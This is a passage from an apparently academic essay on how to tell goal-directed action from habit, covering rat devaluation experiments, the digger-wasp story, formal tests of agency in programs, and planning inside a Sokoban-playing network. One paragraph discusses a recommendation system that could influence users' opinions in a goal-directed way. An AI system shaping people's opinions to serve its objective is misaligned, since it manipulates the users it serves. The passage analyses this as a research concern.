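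This seems a good reply, although the published record comes from one pigeon. It also shows why devaluation isn't enough by itself. If the food had made the pigeon ill, the pigeon might well have lost interest in the light because the light signalled something unpleasant. The pecking could then have passed the desire test even though the pigeon had no useful information about what pecking did. But the result concerns only pecking at that light, and the same bird may do other things because of their effects.

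### When practice makes a habit

Adams found that long training could make the same lever press insensitive to devaluation. A moderately trained rat presses less once the pellets have become unpleasant, but an extensively trained rat keeps pressing, even though it would refuse a pellet if offered one. Practice seems to have changed the rat from an intentional agent into a stimulus-response agent.

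Long training can turn one of an animal's actions into a habit while another remains goal-directed. After long training on both a lever and a chain, rats kept pressing the lever for devalued food but still pulled the chain less. The same can happen in people. A woman who means to drive to the shop on Saturday may take the turning to her office out of habit, then turn round because she still wants milk. As with Anscombe's example of someone who is startled, we can't classify the whole agent from one action without a further assumption.

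The depth-20 program in the series could change in a similar way if it saved the move it chose for each square and, after enough trips, looked the move up instead of searching. It would then take the old route even after someone moved the charger, although its code would still contain the search procedure. Whether we call it an intentional agent might depend on whether anything could make it search again.

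Whether rats form a habit depends on how they are trained as well as how much. They form habits more readily on an interval schedule, in which food becomes available after a certain time and pressing the lever faster hardly helps. They remain more sensitive to the outcome on a ratio schedule, in which more presses produce more food. Having a choice of two actions during training can also keep them goal-directed. Dickinson suggests that an animal that presses constantly no longer finds out what happens when it doesn't press, so it loses the information that pressing makes a difference. On this explanation, long training weakens the animal's belief that pressing produces food rather than its desire for the food.

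Long training doesn't always make behaviour insensitive to devaluation, even in rats. Rats that had practised a sequence of actions for 60 days adjusted their overall performance after devaluation about as well as rats that had practised for 20 days. The two groups differed only in how devaluation affected the times they took to start and finish a sequence.

Studies of brain damage provide some evidence that habits and goal-directed actions depend on different systems. In the experiment with the lever and the chain, both actions stayed sensitive to devaluation after long training in rats with damage to a dopamine pathway, so these rats did not seem to form the habit. When rats with damage to the core of the nucleus accumbens, a structure low in the forebrain, ate their fill of one food, they cut back on both levers instead of only the lever for that food. Damage to the nearby shell left the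 selective response intact. Purely habitual rats should have kept pressing both levers, so damage to the core did not simply replace goal-directed action with habit.

Even if there are two systems, an action need not belong wholly to one of them. Even moderately trained rats usually press a little for food they no longer want. A rat that presses half as often as before might be partly under the control of each system, or might switch between them. A group average could also hide the fact that some animals stopped pressing while others carried on. The devaluation test is therefore clear when a rat stops pressing or presses as much as before, but harder to interpret in between.

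### Mixtures in people, and habits that failed to form

Psychologists also estimate the mix of the two kinds of control in people, usually with the two-step task, a shorter game similar to the one Keramati and colleagues used. As *Binary Theorizing Does Not Account for Action Control* explains, they fit people's choices to a combination of two learning procedures. Model-based learning uses which actions lead to which situations and what those situations are worth. Model-free learning stores only how good each action has been in each situation. Many researchers treat the model-based share as goal-directed control and the model-free share as habit.

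If habit is model-free learning, people who rely more on model-free learning should do worse on devaluation tests. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reviews three studies that tested this prediction. In all three, people with more model-based learning adjusted better when an outcome lost its value, but the amount of model-free learning made no difference. The model-free share in these tasks, and the weight that Keramati and colleagues gave to habit, may therefore measure something other than the habit Adams found in rats.

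That kind of habit has also been hard to produce in people. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported that 15 people who had pressed keys for snacks on three days were less sensitive to devaluation than 16 people who had practised on one day. De Wit and colleagues tried five times to get such an effect, including in two close replications of Tricomi's experiment, and failed each time.

| What people worked for | Number of people | Shorter training | Longer training |
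|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding electric shocks | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal |
| Avoiding loud noises | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal |
| Pictures of coins | 43 | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials per signal |
| Snacks, in New York | 64 | 1 day, about 1,900 presses | 3 days, about 8,600 presses |
| Snacks, in Amsterdam | 51 | 1 day, about 2,100 presses | 3 days, about 11,400 presses |

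In the first experiment, people pressed a left or right foot pedal to prevent a shock to the wrist on that side. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist and told the person that that wrist would get no more shocks. Responses to the signal for that wrist fell by 74 percentage points, while responses to the other signal fell by 2. The drop was not significantly smaller in people who had trained longer. In the snack experiments, people ate as much as they wanted of one snack and then could press for either. They pressed less for the one they had eaten, and again the length of training made no significant difference.

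In the noise experiment, one comparison, between people with 4 trials per signal and people with 48, pointed in the expected direction. But the people with 96 trials, who should have had the strongest habits, did not differ from those with 4. In the coin experiment and both snack experiments, the data favoured, by about four to one, a model in which longer training had no effect on sensitivity to devaluation. This is moderate evidence against an effect of the training that de Wit and colleagues used. People may still be able to form such habits with longer training, since one diary study found that a new everyday habit took 66 days to form on average.

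De Wit and colleagues suggest that healthy people may form habits but easily override them in a quiet laboratory. People in Tricomi's experiment were lying in a noisy brain scanner, which may have made their habits harder to override. The instructions also differed. In the replications, people heard every day that they could stop pressing if they didn't want any more snacks, whereas Tricomi's three-day group heard this only on the first day.

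The devaluation test can't easily distinguish a strong habit from weak goal-directed control, because in either case a person may keep responding after the outcome has lost its value. After longer training, people with obsessive-compulsive disorder did worse than others on the shock-avoidance test. They may have formed stronger habits, or been less able to override ordinary ones. De Wit and colleagues think that current tests mainly measure goal-directed control.

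Later experiments have had more success at inducing habits. In *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023), people trained with a phone game in everyday life, and longer training made them less sensitive to devaluation. However, those who used the game most, and so had more training and rewards, were more likely to stay goal-directed. An exploratory analysis also linked model-free learning with goal-directed behaviour, whereas the usual interpretation links it with habit.

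*Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) reports a task that produced inflexible responding in about an hour. The task aims to detect habits separately from people's ability to control them, which would fix the main weakness of devaluation tests. But the first version excluded about half the participants and the second about 30%, and nobody has checked whether people who respond inflexibly in the task also have stronger habits in daily life. So people can apparently acquire such habits, but more repetition doesn't reliably turn their goal-directed actions into habits.

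### The digger wasp

Philosophers and computer scientists often use a story about a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* as an example of an animal that only seems to have a purpose. The wasp drags a paralysed cricket to her burrow to feed her young, leaves it at the entrance, goes inside as if to check the burrow, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in to check again. In the usual version, an experimenter did this forty times, and the wasp never pulled the cricket straight in. Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for mindless behaviour that looks intelligent, and Dennett retold the story over some thirty years.

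*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces the wasp experiment to the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who published it in 1879. Fabre reported a wasp that repeated the routine forty times, but he also tested another colony of the same species. After two or three repetitions, a wasp in that colony seized the cricket and took it straight down into her burrow, and her neighbours sooner or later did the same. Fabre decided these wasps were the exception, which suited his view that God had given each species fixed instincts.

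The American naturalists George and Elizabeth Peckham then tried the experiment on a related species. Their wasp broke out of the routine on three days, after four to seven repetitions. A popular science book that H. G. Wells wrote with two biologists in 1931 described both results in the same paragraph. The engineer Dean Wooldridge listed that book among his references but left out the Peckhams' result when he told the story in 1963. Hofstadter and Dennett quoted Wooldridge.

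Jane Brockmann published the most thorough version of this experiment in 1985. She tested 31 wasps and moved each one's prey to as many as fifteen positions. Twelve wasps repeated the visit every time, ten broke the routine by dragging the prey in from a new position, five gave up looking for it, and four didn't finish for other reasons. So the behaviour in the story does occur, but not in all digger wasps, or even in all wasps of one species.

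Going back into the burrow may also be useful. Some species go in to turn round before pulling the prey in, and a wasp might inspect the burrow again because of parasites. Brockmann thought that the wasps repositioned their prey because it can easily get stuck if they pull it in backwards. If a wasp needs to go inside for reasons like these each time the prey moves, forty visits don't show that she has lost track of what she is doing.

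Breaking the routine doesn't show that a wasp is pursuing a goal, either. Her tendency to go inside might just weaken with repetition, the way people stop jumping at a repeated noise. Like Bennett's test, the experiment varies the circumstances to see whether the animal still gets the same result, but it doesn't change what the wasp wants or what a visit achieves.

Gerard Baerends came closer to doing that in the 1930s, with a species that supplies several nests with caterpillars. The wasp first visits each nest without carrying prey, and later brings more caterpillars. Baerends swapped the caterpillars in artificial nests and showed that this visit determined how many she brought for the rest of that day and even the next. This is much more flexible than the story suggests, though a rule such as "if there are few caterpillars, fetch more" might explain it. We would learn more by making the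 extra caterpillars useless in a way evolution hadn't prepared her for. Heyes and Dickinson recommend testing animals in unnatural situations like this, because in natural ones evolution can make a reflex look like a sensible choice.

Keijzer suggests two reasons why people kept repeating the simple version of the wasp story. It suits both those who think insects differ completely from people and those who think people are complicated mechanisms like insects. It also makes us stop seeing the wasp as an agent once we learn that an experimenter can control her. But a rat will also press a lever on cue, and we can't tell from this why it presses. We find that out by changing the value of the food or the effect of pressing the lever.

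### Does passing the tests show belief or intention?

Someone could accept that a rat presses the lever to get food but deny that it believes or intends anything, partly because simple associations may explain its behaviour. *Two kinds of purposive action* describes the standard view, on which associations explain mere responses, while purposive actions need an explanation that gives the agent's reasons. On that view, if the rat passes the tests by association, its lever press seems to be a mere response.

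De Wit and Dickinson (2009), in *Associative theories of goal-directed behaviour*, argue that associations can capture what we describe as acting on beliefs and desires. In one arrangement they discuss, thinking of food reminds a rat of the action that has produced it before. In the other, thinking of the action reminds the rat of the food, and the rat can then act or not depending on how much it values the food.

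In the second arrangement, the rat uses information about where its action leads, so it acts for the sake of an outcome in the sense needed here, even if no step in the process looks like reasoning. The program at depth 20 also uses a map, though one stored as electrical charges. The first arrangement is less convincing, because the thought of food could trigger pressing just as the sight of a lever does. This is another reason to test the belief criterion separately rather than rely on devaluation alone.

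Another objection is that a belief must be available for many purposes. A person who believes that the shop sells milk can use this to get milk, advise a neighbour or avoid the dairy aisle, whereas a rat may be able to use what it knows about the lever only at the lever. Hurley replies that animals can have "islands of practical rationality", where they act for reasons they can't apply elsewhere. In her view, an agent must be able to make mistakes, but it doesn't have to be able to combine each thing it knows with everything else.

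The rats that had become ill but hadn't tasted the sucrose again may have been making such a mistake. They worked for something they would have found unpleasant, which made sense if they still valued it as before. Pressing from habit would look the same, but tasting the sucrose again reduced pressing before any press produced more sucrose, which is evidence for a mistake.

Readers who find "belief" too strong a word can use the phrase "belief-like and desire-like representations" from Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*. It means information about which states of the world are most probable and which are most valuable. An intentional agent in the broad sense needs only these representations. Lever pressing alone doesn't show that a rat meets a stricter definition that also requires awareness of its reasons or of itself. Hegarty (2025), in *Practically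 Rational Animals*, argues that animals are probably self-conscious if they work out for themselves new ways of getting what they want. A rat that repeats an action its trainers have rewarded many times isn't clearly doing that.

The word "intention" also covers more than these experiments test. A rat that presses less when it no longer wants the food may have been pressing with the intention of getting it, much as Anscombe thought a cat stalking a bird intends to catch it. But people also form intentions about later actions, such as deciding in the morning to buy milk on the way home. A devaluation test gives no evidence that rats form intentions of this kind.

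## Mathematical tests for goal-directed behaviour in programs

Programs are easier to test than rats because an experimenter can run a program thousands of times, change anything in its surroundings, and calculate exactly how well an explanation predicts the program's behaviour. Several groups of computer scientists have used these advantages to develop mathematical versions of the kind of question that Bennett and Dennett asked.

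### Comparing a goal with a lookup table

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, start from Dennett's intentional stance and calculate how probable it is that a system is an agent, using only its inputs and outputs. They compare two kinds of explanation. A device explanation lists what the system does in response to each input. An agent explanation names a goal and assumes that the system usually takes one of the best actions for reaching it. If an observer starts out thinking that the two kinds are equally likely, Bayes' rule tells her what to think after watching the system:

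probability that it is an agent = *G* / (*G* + *D*)

*G* is the probability of the observed moves if the system was pursuing a goal, averaged over the goals under consideration. *D* is the probability of the same moves if the system was following an input-output rule, averaged over the possible rules.

Suppose a robot enters ten squares where nobody has seen it before. It can make four moves from each, and every time it moves towards the charger. If the charger is its goal, each of these moves had a probability of 0.9, which allows for occasional mistakes. If it is using a lookup table, the row for a new square could contain any of the four moves, so each had a probability of 0.25. Each move therefore favours the goal explanation by a factor of 0.9/0.25 = 3.6, and ten moves favour it by 3.6^10, or about 366,000 to 1.

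The observer may have thought of the charger only after she saw where the robot was going. To correct for this, she should divide the ratio by the number of places it could have been heading for. If there were 16, that leaves about 22,850 to 1. If she started out thinking that a goal and a table were equally likely, she should now be more than 99.99% sure that the robot has a goal. If she started out giving the goal one chance in a million, she should now give it only about 2%.

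The odds in favour of the goal stop growing if the robot keeps making the same trip. The observer now knows what the table would have to contain in those ten rows, so she can use them to predict the next lap. If the table also gives each move a probability of 0.9, each further move multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.9 = 1, and they stay at 366,000 to 1.

Orseau and colleagues' device explanations adjust more slowly than this. If the system has made the same move on all *n* earlier visits, they give that move a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 4), which is 1/4 on the first visit, 2/5 on the second and 1/2 on the third. With such tables, the second lap would multiply the odds in favour of the goal by about 3,300 and the third by about 360. By the 27th lap the table would predict the moves as well as the goal does. After that the odds would slowly fall, because the table's predictions would keep improving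 while the goal still gave each move a probability of 0.9. To get more evidence for the goal, the observer has to put the robot somewhere new or move the charger, as Bennett would have advised.

Orseau and colleagues tried their method on a yellow triangle that moved around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. In the agent explanations, the triangle was heading for one of the balloons and sometimes made mistakes. In the device explanations, its next move depended only on its last move and on what was in the square ahead. Each device was a table with 24 rows, one for each combination of the four possible last moves and six kinds of square.

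| What the triangle did | Better explanation | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 250 million to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The slow trip produced higher odds than the direct one because it was long and hard to explain without treating the triangle as an agent. On the direct trip, a device could predict many of the moves with a rule such as "if the square ahead is empty, keep going". The higher odds therefore don't mean that the slow triangle was more of an agent.

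Both explanations predicted the random triangle's path poorly. Giving every move a one-in-four chance would have predicted it about 20 times better than the device explanation did, but the formula compares only those two explanations.

In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned round and went to the green one. The odds favoured the device explanation by about a trillion to one when each agent explanation had to name a single goal for the whole trip, but favoured the agent explanation by about 700 trillion to one when the goal could change partway. The triangle's moves were the same in both calculations, so even enormous odds are unreliable when the list of explanations being compared is poor.

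Orseau and colleagues also use "agent" more broadly than "intentional agent". One of their examples is the policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays Go. The network can play well by reacting to the current position, without looking ahead. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a long list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short. So even when the method shows that a goal is a good summary of what a system does, it can't show that the system uses information about where its moves lead.

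### Changing what the actions do

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that Orseau and colleagues' method considers only what a system actually does, so it might count a rock as an agent if the rock happened to be the right size to block a pipe. They propose that agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. The rock would not change if the pipe were wider, but a firm that sets its prices to make a profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

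The main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse can go left or right, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time it slips and ends up on the other side. The cheese is on the right nine times out of ten. If the mouse heads right, it gets the cheese with probability (0.75 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.1) = 0.7, and if it heads left, with probability 0.3. If the experimenters change the ice so that the mouse slips three times out of four, heading left gives it a 0.7 chance of getting the cheese. A mouse that goes right in order to get cheese should then learn over repeated trials to go left.

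The experimenters can also find out what the mouse is after by cutting causal links. If they make the mouse's position irrelevant to whether it gets cheese, the mouse should stop adjusting to changes in the ice. If it does stop, it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. If they make its choices irrelevant to its position, it should stop adjusting to where the cheese is as well. If it still adjusts, it is not doing so because of what its choices bring about. The pigeon that kept going back to pecking a light failed a similar test.

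Kenton and colleagues use the method to check a proposal for making recommendation systems safer. The proposal was to reward a system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for actual clicks, so that it would gain nothing by changing the user's opinions. But developers often build such models from data about past users. If people began to react differently to recommendations, the model's predictions would change, and so would the system's choices. The system would then be influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way, according to the causal test.

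Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies decisions and goals under certain assumptions, including that agents always respond to a change in the best possible way and that experimenters can alter every causal link in the model. Real animals and programs rarely meet these conditions. One that fails to adapt may still have a goal, but not have noticed the change or found a good response.

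### A planner and its copied table

The causal test can separate programs that Orseau and colleagues' formula can't. Suppose we put the depth-20 program on each of the 99 squares without the charger, write down the move it makes, and give the list to a second robot as a lookup table. The two robots make the same move from every square in that room, so calculating *G* and *D* from their moves gives the same answer for both.

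Now suppose someone rewires both robots so that each command drives them in the opposite direction, and gives both programs this information. The planner works out where each command now leads and chooses different ones, so its robot still reaches the charger. The table cannot use the information, so it sends the same commands as before, and its robot drives away from the charger until it hits a wall.

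The comparison is fair only if the planner gets information about the rewiring. Otherwise its robot also goes the wrong way, like the shopper who walks to a shop without knowing it has shut. Kenton and colleagues therefore require that the system be aware of the change or able to learn about it.

We could also copy the planner's moves into the second robot again after every change. The table and the person copying it would then adapt together, although the table alone still wouldn't. Kenton and colleagues make the same point about thermostats. If someone altered a heater so that it cooled the room, an existing thermostat would carry on as before, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known. On their account, the thermostat alone is not an agent, but the thermostat together with the process that created it is. They treat most programs trained by trial and error in the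 same way. Once training ends and the program's rules stop changing, it usually can't adapt to a change in what its actions do, but the training process could have produced a different program.

The copied table is therefore a stimulus-response agent, not a borderline case. It is good at reaching the charger because a planner computed the moves.

A giant table with a row for every arrangement of walls, chargers and wiring would pass the causal test, as it passed Bennett's. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) builds on Kenton and colleagues' definition but would exclude the table, because it also requires a system to represent how its actions are related to their outcomes. The planner does this with its map, whereas the table contains only moves. To check this condition, an observer has to look inside the program, not just watch what it does.

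### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

The causal test gives a yes-or-no answer. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness. It measures how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming it is pursuing a certain goal than by assuming it chooses at random.

To calculate the score, we need to know what a system with that goal would do. MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of success, from hopeless to perfect, because a clumsy agent still has a goal. For each level, they model the system's behaviour as being as random as that level allows, so that they assume nothing about the system except its goal and how well it achieves it. The score comes from whichever of these models best predicts the actual behaviour.

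In an example from MacDermott and colleagues, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best model gives a probability of 0.8 to going towards the cheese and 0.2 to going away. Each prediction is measured by the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to what happened, which is 0 for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise. The model averages (0.8 × ln 0.8) + (0.2 × ln 0.2) = −0.50, while random guessing averages ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one that goes towards it half the time scores 0.

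A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the score measures how hard it would be to get such a consistent result by accident, and the mouse's behaviour is clearly related to the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues mention that anyone who dislikes this result can give the score a minus sign when the system does worse than chance. They also prove that the score is zero for any outcome the system can't affect, such as tomorrow's weather in the mouse's case.

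They tested the measure on a small grid in which a program tries to reach a corner without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. As they made the program's moves more random, its score fell towards zero. The score also fell when they enlarged the target from one square to four, because reaching a large target is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. When they instead let a neural network search for the goal that best predicted the moves, the score stayed high as the target grew. The program always went to the nearest target squares, so its behaviour was better described by a narrower goal than the one they had set. A later paper, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), applies other measures of this kind to language models on grids.

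The planner and its copied table get the same score in the original room, because the calculation depends only on what they do there. MacDermott and colleagues point out a related weakness, that two almost identical programs can get very different scores if different first moves lead them to spend their time in different parts of the grid. They suggest that changing the situation, as Kenton and colleagues do, may help separate a system's real goals from ones that merely fit its behaviour in familiar conditions.

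The score also depends on which outcomes we consider. If we allow goals about the system's own actions, any program that never chooses at random gets the highest possible score, because we can say its goal is to do exactly what it does. If we leave out the system's actual goal, its score may be misleadingly low, so a low score doesn't show that a system has no goals. MacDermott and colleagues therefore recommend treating the score as a measure of the evidence that the chosen outcomes provide.

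### Which outcomes the system intends

A system that pursues a goal also causes many things it isn't trying to cause. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a way that separates these side effects from intended outcomes. In the definition's simplest form, an agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would have been just as good for it, had that action also been guaranteed to cause the outcome.

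Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance money, and he knows that the fire will also destroy his neighbour Alice's car. If he could get the money without starting a fire, he would have no reason to start one, so he intends to get the money. If Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still want to start the fire, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car. This matches Anscombe's distinction between what people intend and what they merely foresee. Ward and colleagues note a broader notion of intent that also includes side effects that are almost certain to happen.

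The simple version fails when someone acts for several reasons, none of which would be enough alone. Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, impress her friends and pay less tax. If she were guaranteed only the tax deduction, giving her money away would still be better than keeping it. Ward and colleagues therefore let several outcomes satisfy the definition as a set. They require the smallest such set because a larger one could include the charity's newsletter, which Alice also receives but doesn't care about.

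An agent's intentions also depend on its beliefs. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. He wanted his uncle dead and he caused the death, but he didn't intend to cause it by running over the pedestrian.

We often can't find out what a program believes or wants, so Ward and colleagues also give a version of the definition that uses only behaviour. The experimenter guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system then behaves differently. They apply this to programs that other researchers had trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin. One program had trained with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin right in front of it, it still went to the right-hand end, so getting the coin was not a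 sufficient reason for what it did. Another program had trained with the coin in many different places. It stopped travelling to the end when the coin was put right in front of it, so on this definition it had intended to get the coin. Before the experimenters moved the coin, both programs would have looked as if they were trying to get it.

We can do the same with the two robots. If we put the charger under the planner's robot and enter the charger's new location, the robot stays where it is. The robot with the copied table drives off the charger towards the old location. But if we charge the planner's robot through a cable while it is driving to the charger, it keeps going. So the program aims to reach a certain square, and charging the battery is the designer's purpose.

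Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural version agrees with the one based on beliefs and wants if the system always responds optimally to changes and changes its behaviour only when it benefits. Otherwise, a system can satisfy the behavioural version without having the intention, because it may react to the experimenter's intervention for some other reason. Language models, for example, may change their behaviour because of small changes in wording. Devaluation experiments on rats have a similar weakness.

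### Does the answer depend on the observer?

All these methods require someone to choose which goals, rules or outcomes to consider. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that this is unavoidable. They start from a widely used definition: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to pursue that goal. They argue that an observer must make a choice before checking each of these properties, and they call the set of choices a reference frame.

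| Property | What the observer chooses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Where the system ends | A stick may or may not count as part of the person holding it |
| Source of its actions | Which causes and effects to include | A wall "falls over", but the movement began with a wrecking ball |
| Goal | Which goals are meaningful | We could say that a rock's goal is to convince everyone that it is a rock |
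| Adaptation | Which changes in behaviour count | A fixed rule gives different outputs for different inputs, but the rule itself never changes |

Kenton and colleagues had already made this point about their own method, using a thermometer as an example. A designer draws a blueprint, someone builds a thermometer from it, and the thermometer gives correct or incorrect readings. If we include all three stages, the method labels the blueprint as a decision and correct readings as its goal. If we leave out the blueprint, it labels the thermometer as the decision. If we leave out the readings, it labels the thermometer as the goal. Kenton and colleagues don't think these results conflict, because each reasonably describes part of the same process.

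*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) treats a system's goal as something the observer imposes, and says that another observer might attribute different goals and beliefs to the same system. The observer may be, for example, an engineer with a specification for a robot or a biologist with a hypothesis about how an organism evolved.

### Arbitrary or only relative

Abel and colleagues call the choices in a reference frame arbitrary. Their argument shows that the observer has to choose, but not that every choice is equally good. Speed is also relative to a frame. A passenger on a train is at rest relative to her seat and moving at 100 miles an hour relative to the track. Neither description is arbitrary, and everyone who measures her speed relative to the track will get the same result.

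Some of the choices in their examples are bad. Saying that a rock's goal is to convince everyone that it is a rock doesn't help us predict anything we didn't already know. Dennett's lectern example has the same problem. If we allow goals about a program's own actions, every program without randomness gets the maximum score, so the score doesn't distinguish between them. Abel and colleagues suggest that observers might choose the frame that predicts or explains best, but leave open how to do this. They present their argument as philosophical, without a formal definition of a frame or a proof.

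Whether the planner and its copied table differ depends on the frame the observer chooses. If she draws the boundary around each program and lets the wiring change, only the planner adapts. If she considers only one unchanging room, she can't tell them apart. If she includes an engineer who keeps recopying the table, both systems adapt, but she is then classifying the table and the engineer together. None of these frames makes the table an agent and the planner a mere device. To get that result, she would have to count the engineer as part of the table while withholding information about the rewiring from the planner.

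*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) rules out that kind of comparison. It defines an agent relative to several stated choices, including what counts as outside the system and how far ahead to look, and it compares systems only under matching choices. It says this relativity is "not an arbitrary observer effect", because the choices are part of specifying what we are studying. This seems the right way to understand relativity to a frame. "Is this an agent?" is an incomplete question until we say what the system includes and which changes we are interested in, but after that the observer can't choose the answer.

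Other replies reject relativity altogether. Kagan and colleagues object that Abel and colleagues make agency "a property of perspective rather than of the system itself", so that it could no longer be an objective feature of anything. This doesn't follow, because a measurement can be both relative and objective, as speed is. Kagan and colleagues' own test, which looks at whether a system's rules change with its activity, also depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. The copied table's rules never change, but if the system also includes a person who revises the table after each failure, its rules might. Kagan and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between a system and its environment can be fuzzy, especially when one system operates inside another.

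A good poker player can lose because of bad cards, so we can't judge her ability from a single result. We need to know what she would have done with other cards. This is a reason to prefer Kenton and colleagues' test to a score based on one setting, but we still have to choose which other settings matter.

*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) also argues for an account that depends less on the observer. It objects that under approaches like the intentional stance, whether a system counts as an agent may depend on the level of agency the observer assumes. It favours theories that explain how an agent itself initiates an action. However, we would still have to define the agent's boundary before we could say that an action began inside it.

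Relativity to a frame and vagueness are separate problems, so solving one doesn't solve the other. Two observers can agree on the boundary, the possible changes and the goal, and still disagree about whether the program at depth 1 is an agent. The program changes direction if the charger moves, and it can cope with the rewiring, but a wall stops it. Kenton and colleagues' procedure needs only one suitable change in behaviour to count a system as an agent, so the program passes. An observer who thinks an agent must also be able to get round obstacles can accept every measurement and still say the program fails.

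## Planning inside trained neural networks and language models

A large language model takes in a text and calculates how likely each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary is to come next. A short program picks a probable one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. After training, the numbers inside the model stay fixed, and it has no memory apart from the text. This sounds like Nilsson's machine, which reacts only to current stimuli. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) compare such a model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs.

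Engineers turn these models into agents by connecting them to other software, so that the model's words can start a web search or run a program, and the results are added to the text. Chai and Railton's working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated July 2026) describes an agent asked to buy a cinema ticket. Without being told what steps to take, it checks what is showing, reads reviews, considers what the person has liked before and buys a ticket. We might call the system a reflex after watching it produce one word, but compare it to the shopper after watching the whole errand.

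The model only turns text into a word, but this doesn't settle the matter, because the depth-20 program also only turns a position into a move. The model can't be a lookup table, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^4,699 texts of 1,000 tokens, far too many to store. It has to compute its answers, and we need to know whether the computation uses information about what will come later. Researchers can investigate this by reading and changing the numbers inside the network.

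### A game-playing network that learned to plan

In the puzzle Sokoban, the player walks around a small grid and pushes boxes onto targets. One careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so thinking ahead helps. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a neural network that learned to play by trial and error over 250 million steps, on eight-by-eight grids with four boxes. The network had no built-in model of the game and no built-in search procedure like the one in the depth-20 program. It played better if it had to stand still for a few turns first, which could mean it used the time to plan. But a complicated set of rules of thumb might also explain this, so Bush and colleagues examined the network's internal workings.

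They count a system as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They looked for such sequences using probes, which are simple formulas that estimate a piece of information from a network's internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Either could also predict "never". The probes used only the 32 numbers that a layer of the network holds for that square, yet they did far better than probes that used the board itself, so the network had apparently already computed where the player would go.

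When Bush and colleagues drew the guesses as arrows on the board, the arrows usually joined up into routes from boxes to targets. Some routes grew forwards from a box and others backwards from a target. Sometimes a longer route replaced a short one that turned out to be blocked. When the player had to stand still for five turns, the arrows became better predictions of its later moves.

An accurate prediction inside the network might still have no influence on its moves, so Bush and colleagues tested this by changing the arrows. They designed levels with a short route and a long route to the same result, in which the network normally took the short one. They then added the internal pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction to a square at the start of the long route. The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long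 route, compared with how often it did so when they added random patterns of similar strength.

| Layer changed | Player's route: probe patterns | Player's route: random patterns | Box's route: probe patterns | Box's route: random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

There were 200 levels of each kind. The results for random patterns varied a lot between sets, but they varied least for boxes in the third layer, so the gap is clearest there.

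The player's response to the added patterns looks more like a change of plan than a simple push away from the short way. The changes affected squares that the player had not yet reached, and in the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the arrows rearranged themselves into a new route along the long way.

The Sokoban network is model-free in the engineer's sense, since nobody gave it a model of the game, yet it learned to predict where its actions would lead. This result also complicates psychologists' common practice of treating model-free learning as habit, because it shows that we can't tell from how a system was trained whether it acts from habit.

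The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker than the evidence that it has them, because most of it consists of examples in which the network replaced a bad route with a better one. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in one other game and in another kind of network, but they say it is still unknown whether networks in general learn to plan. Their main experiment changed the network's route rather than its goal, so it didn't repeat the test in which a rat learns that its food has become unpleasant.

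### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

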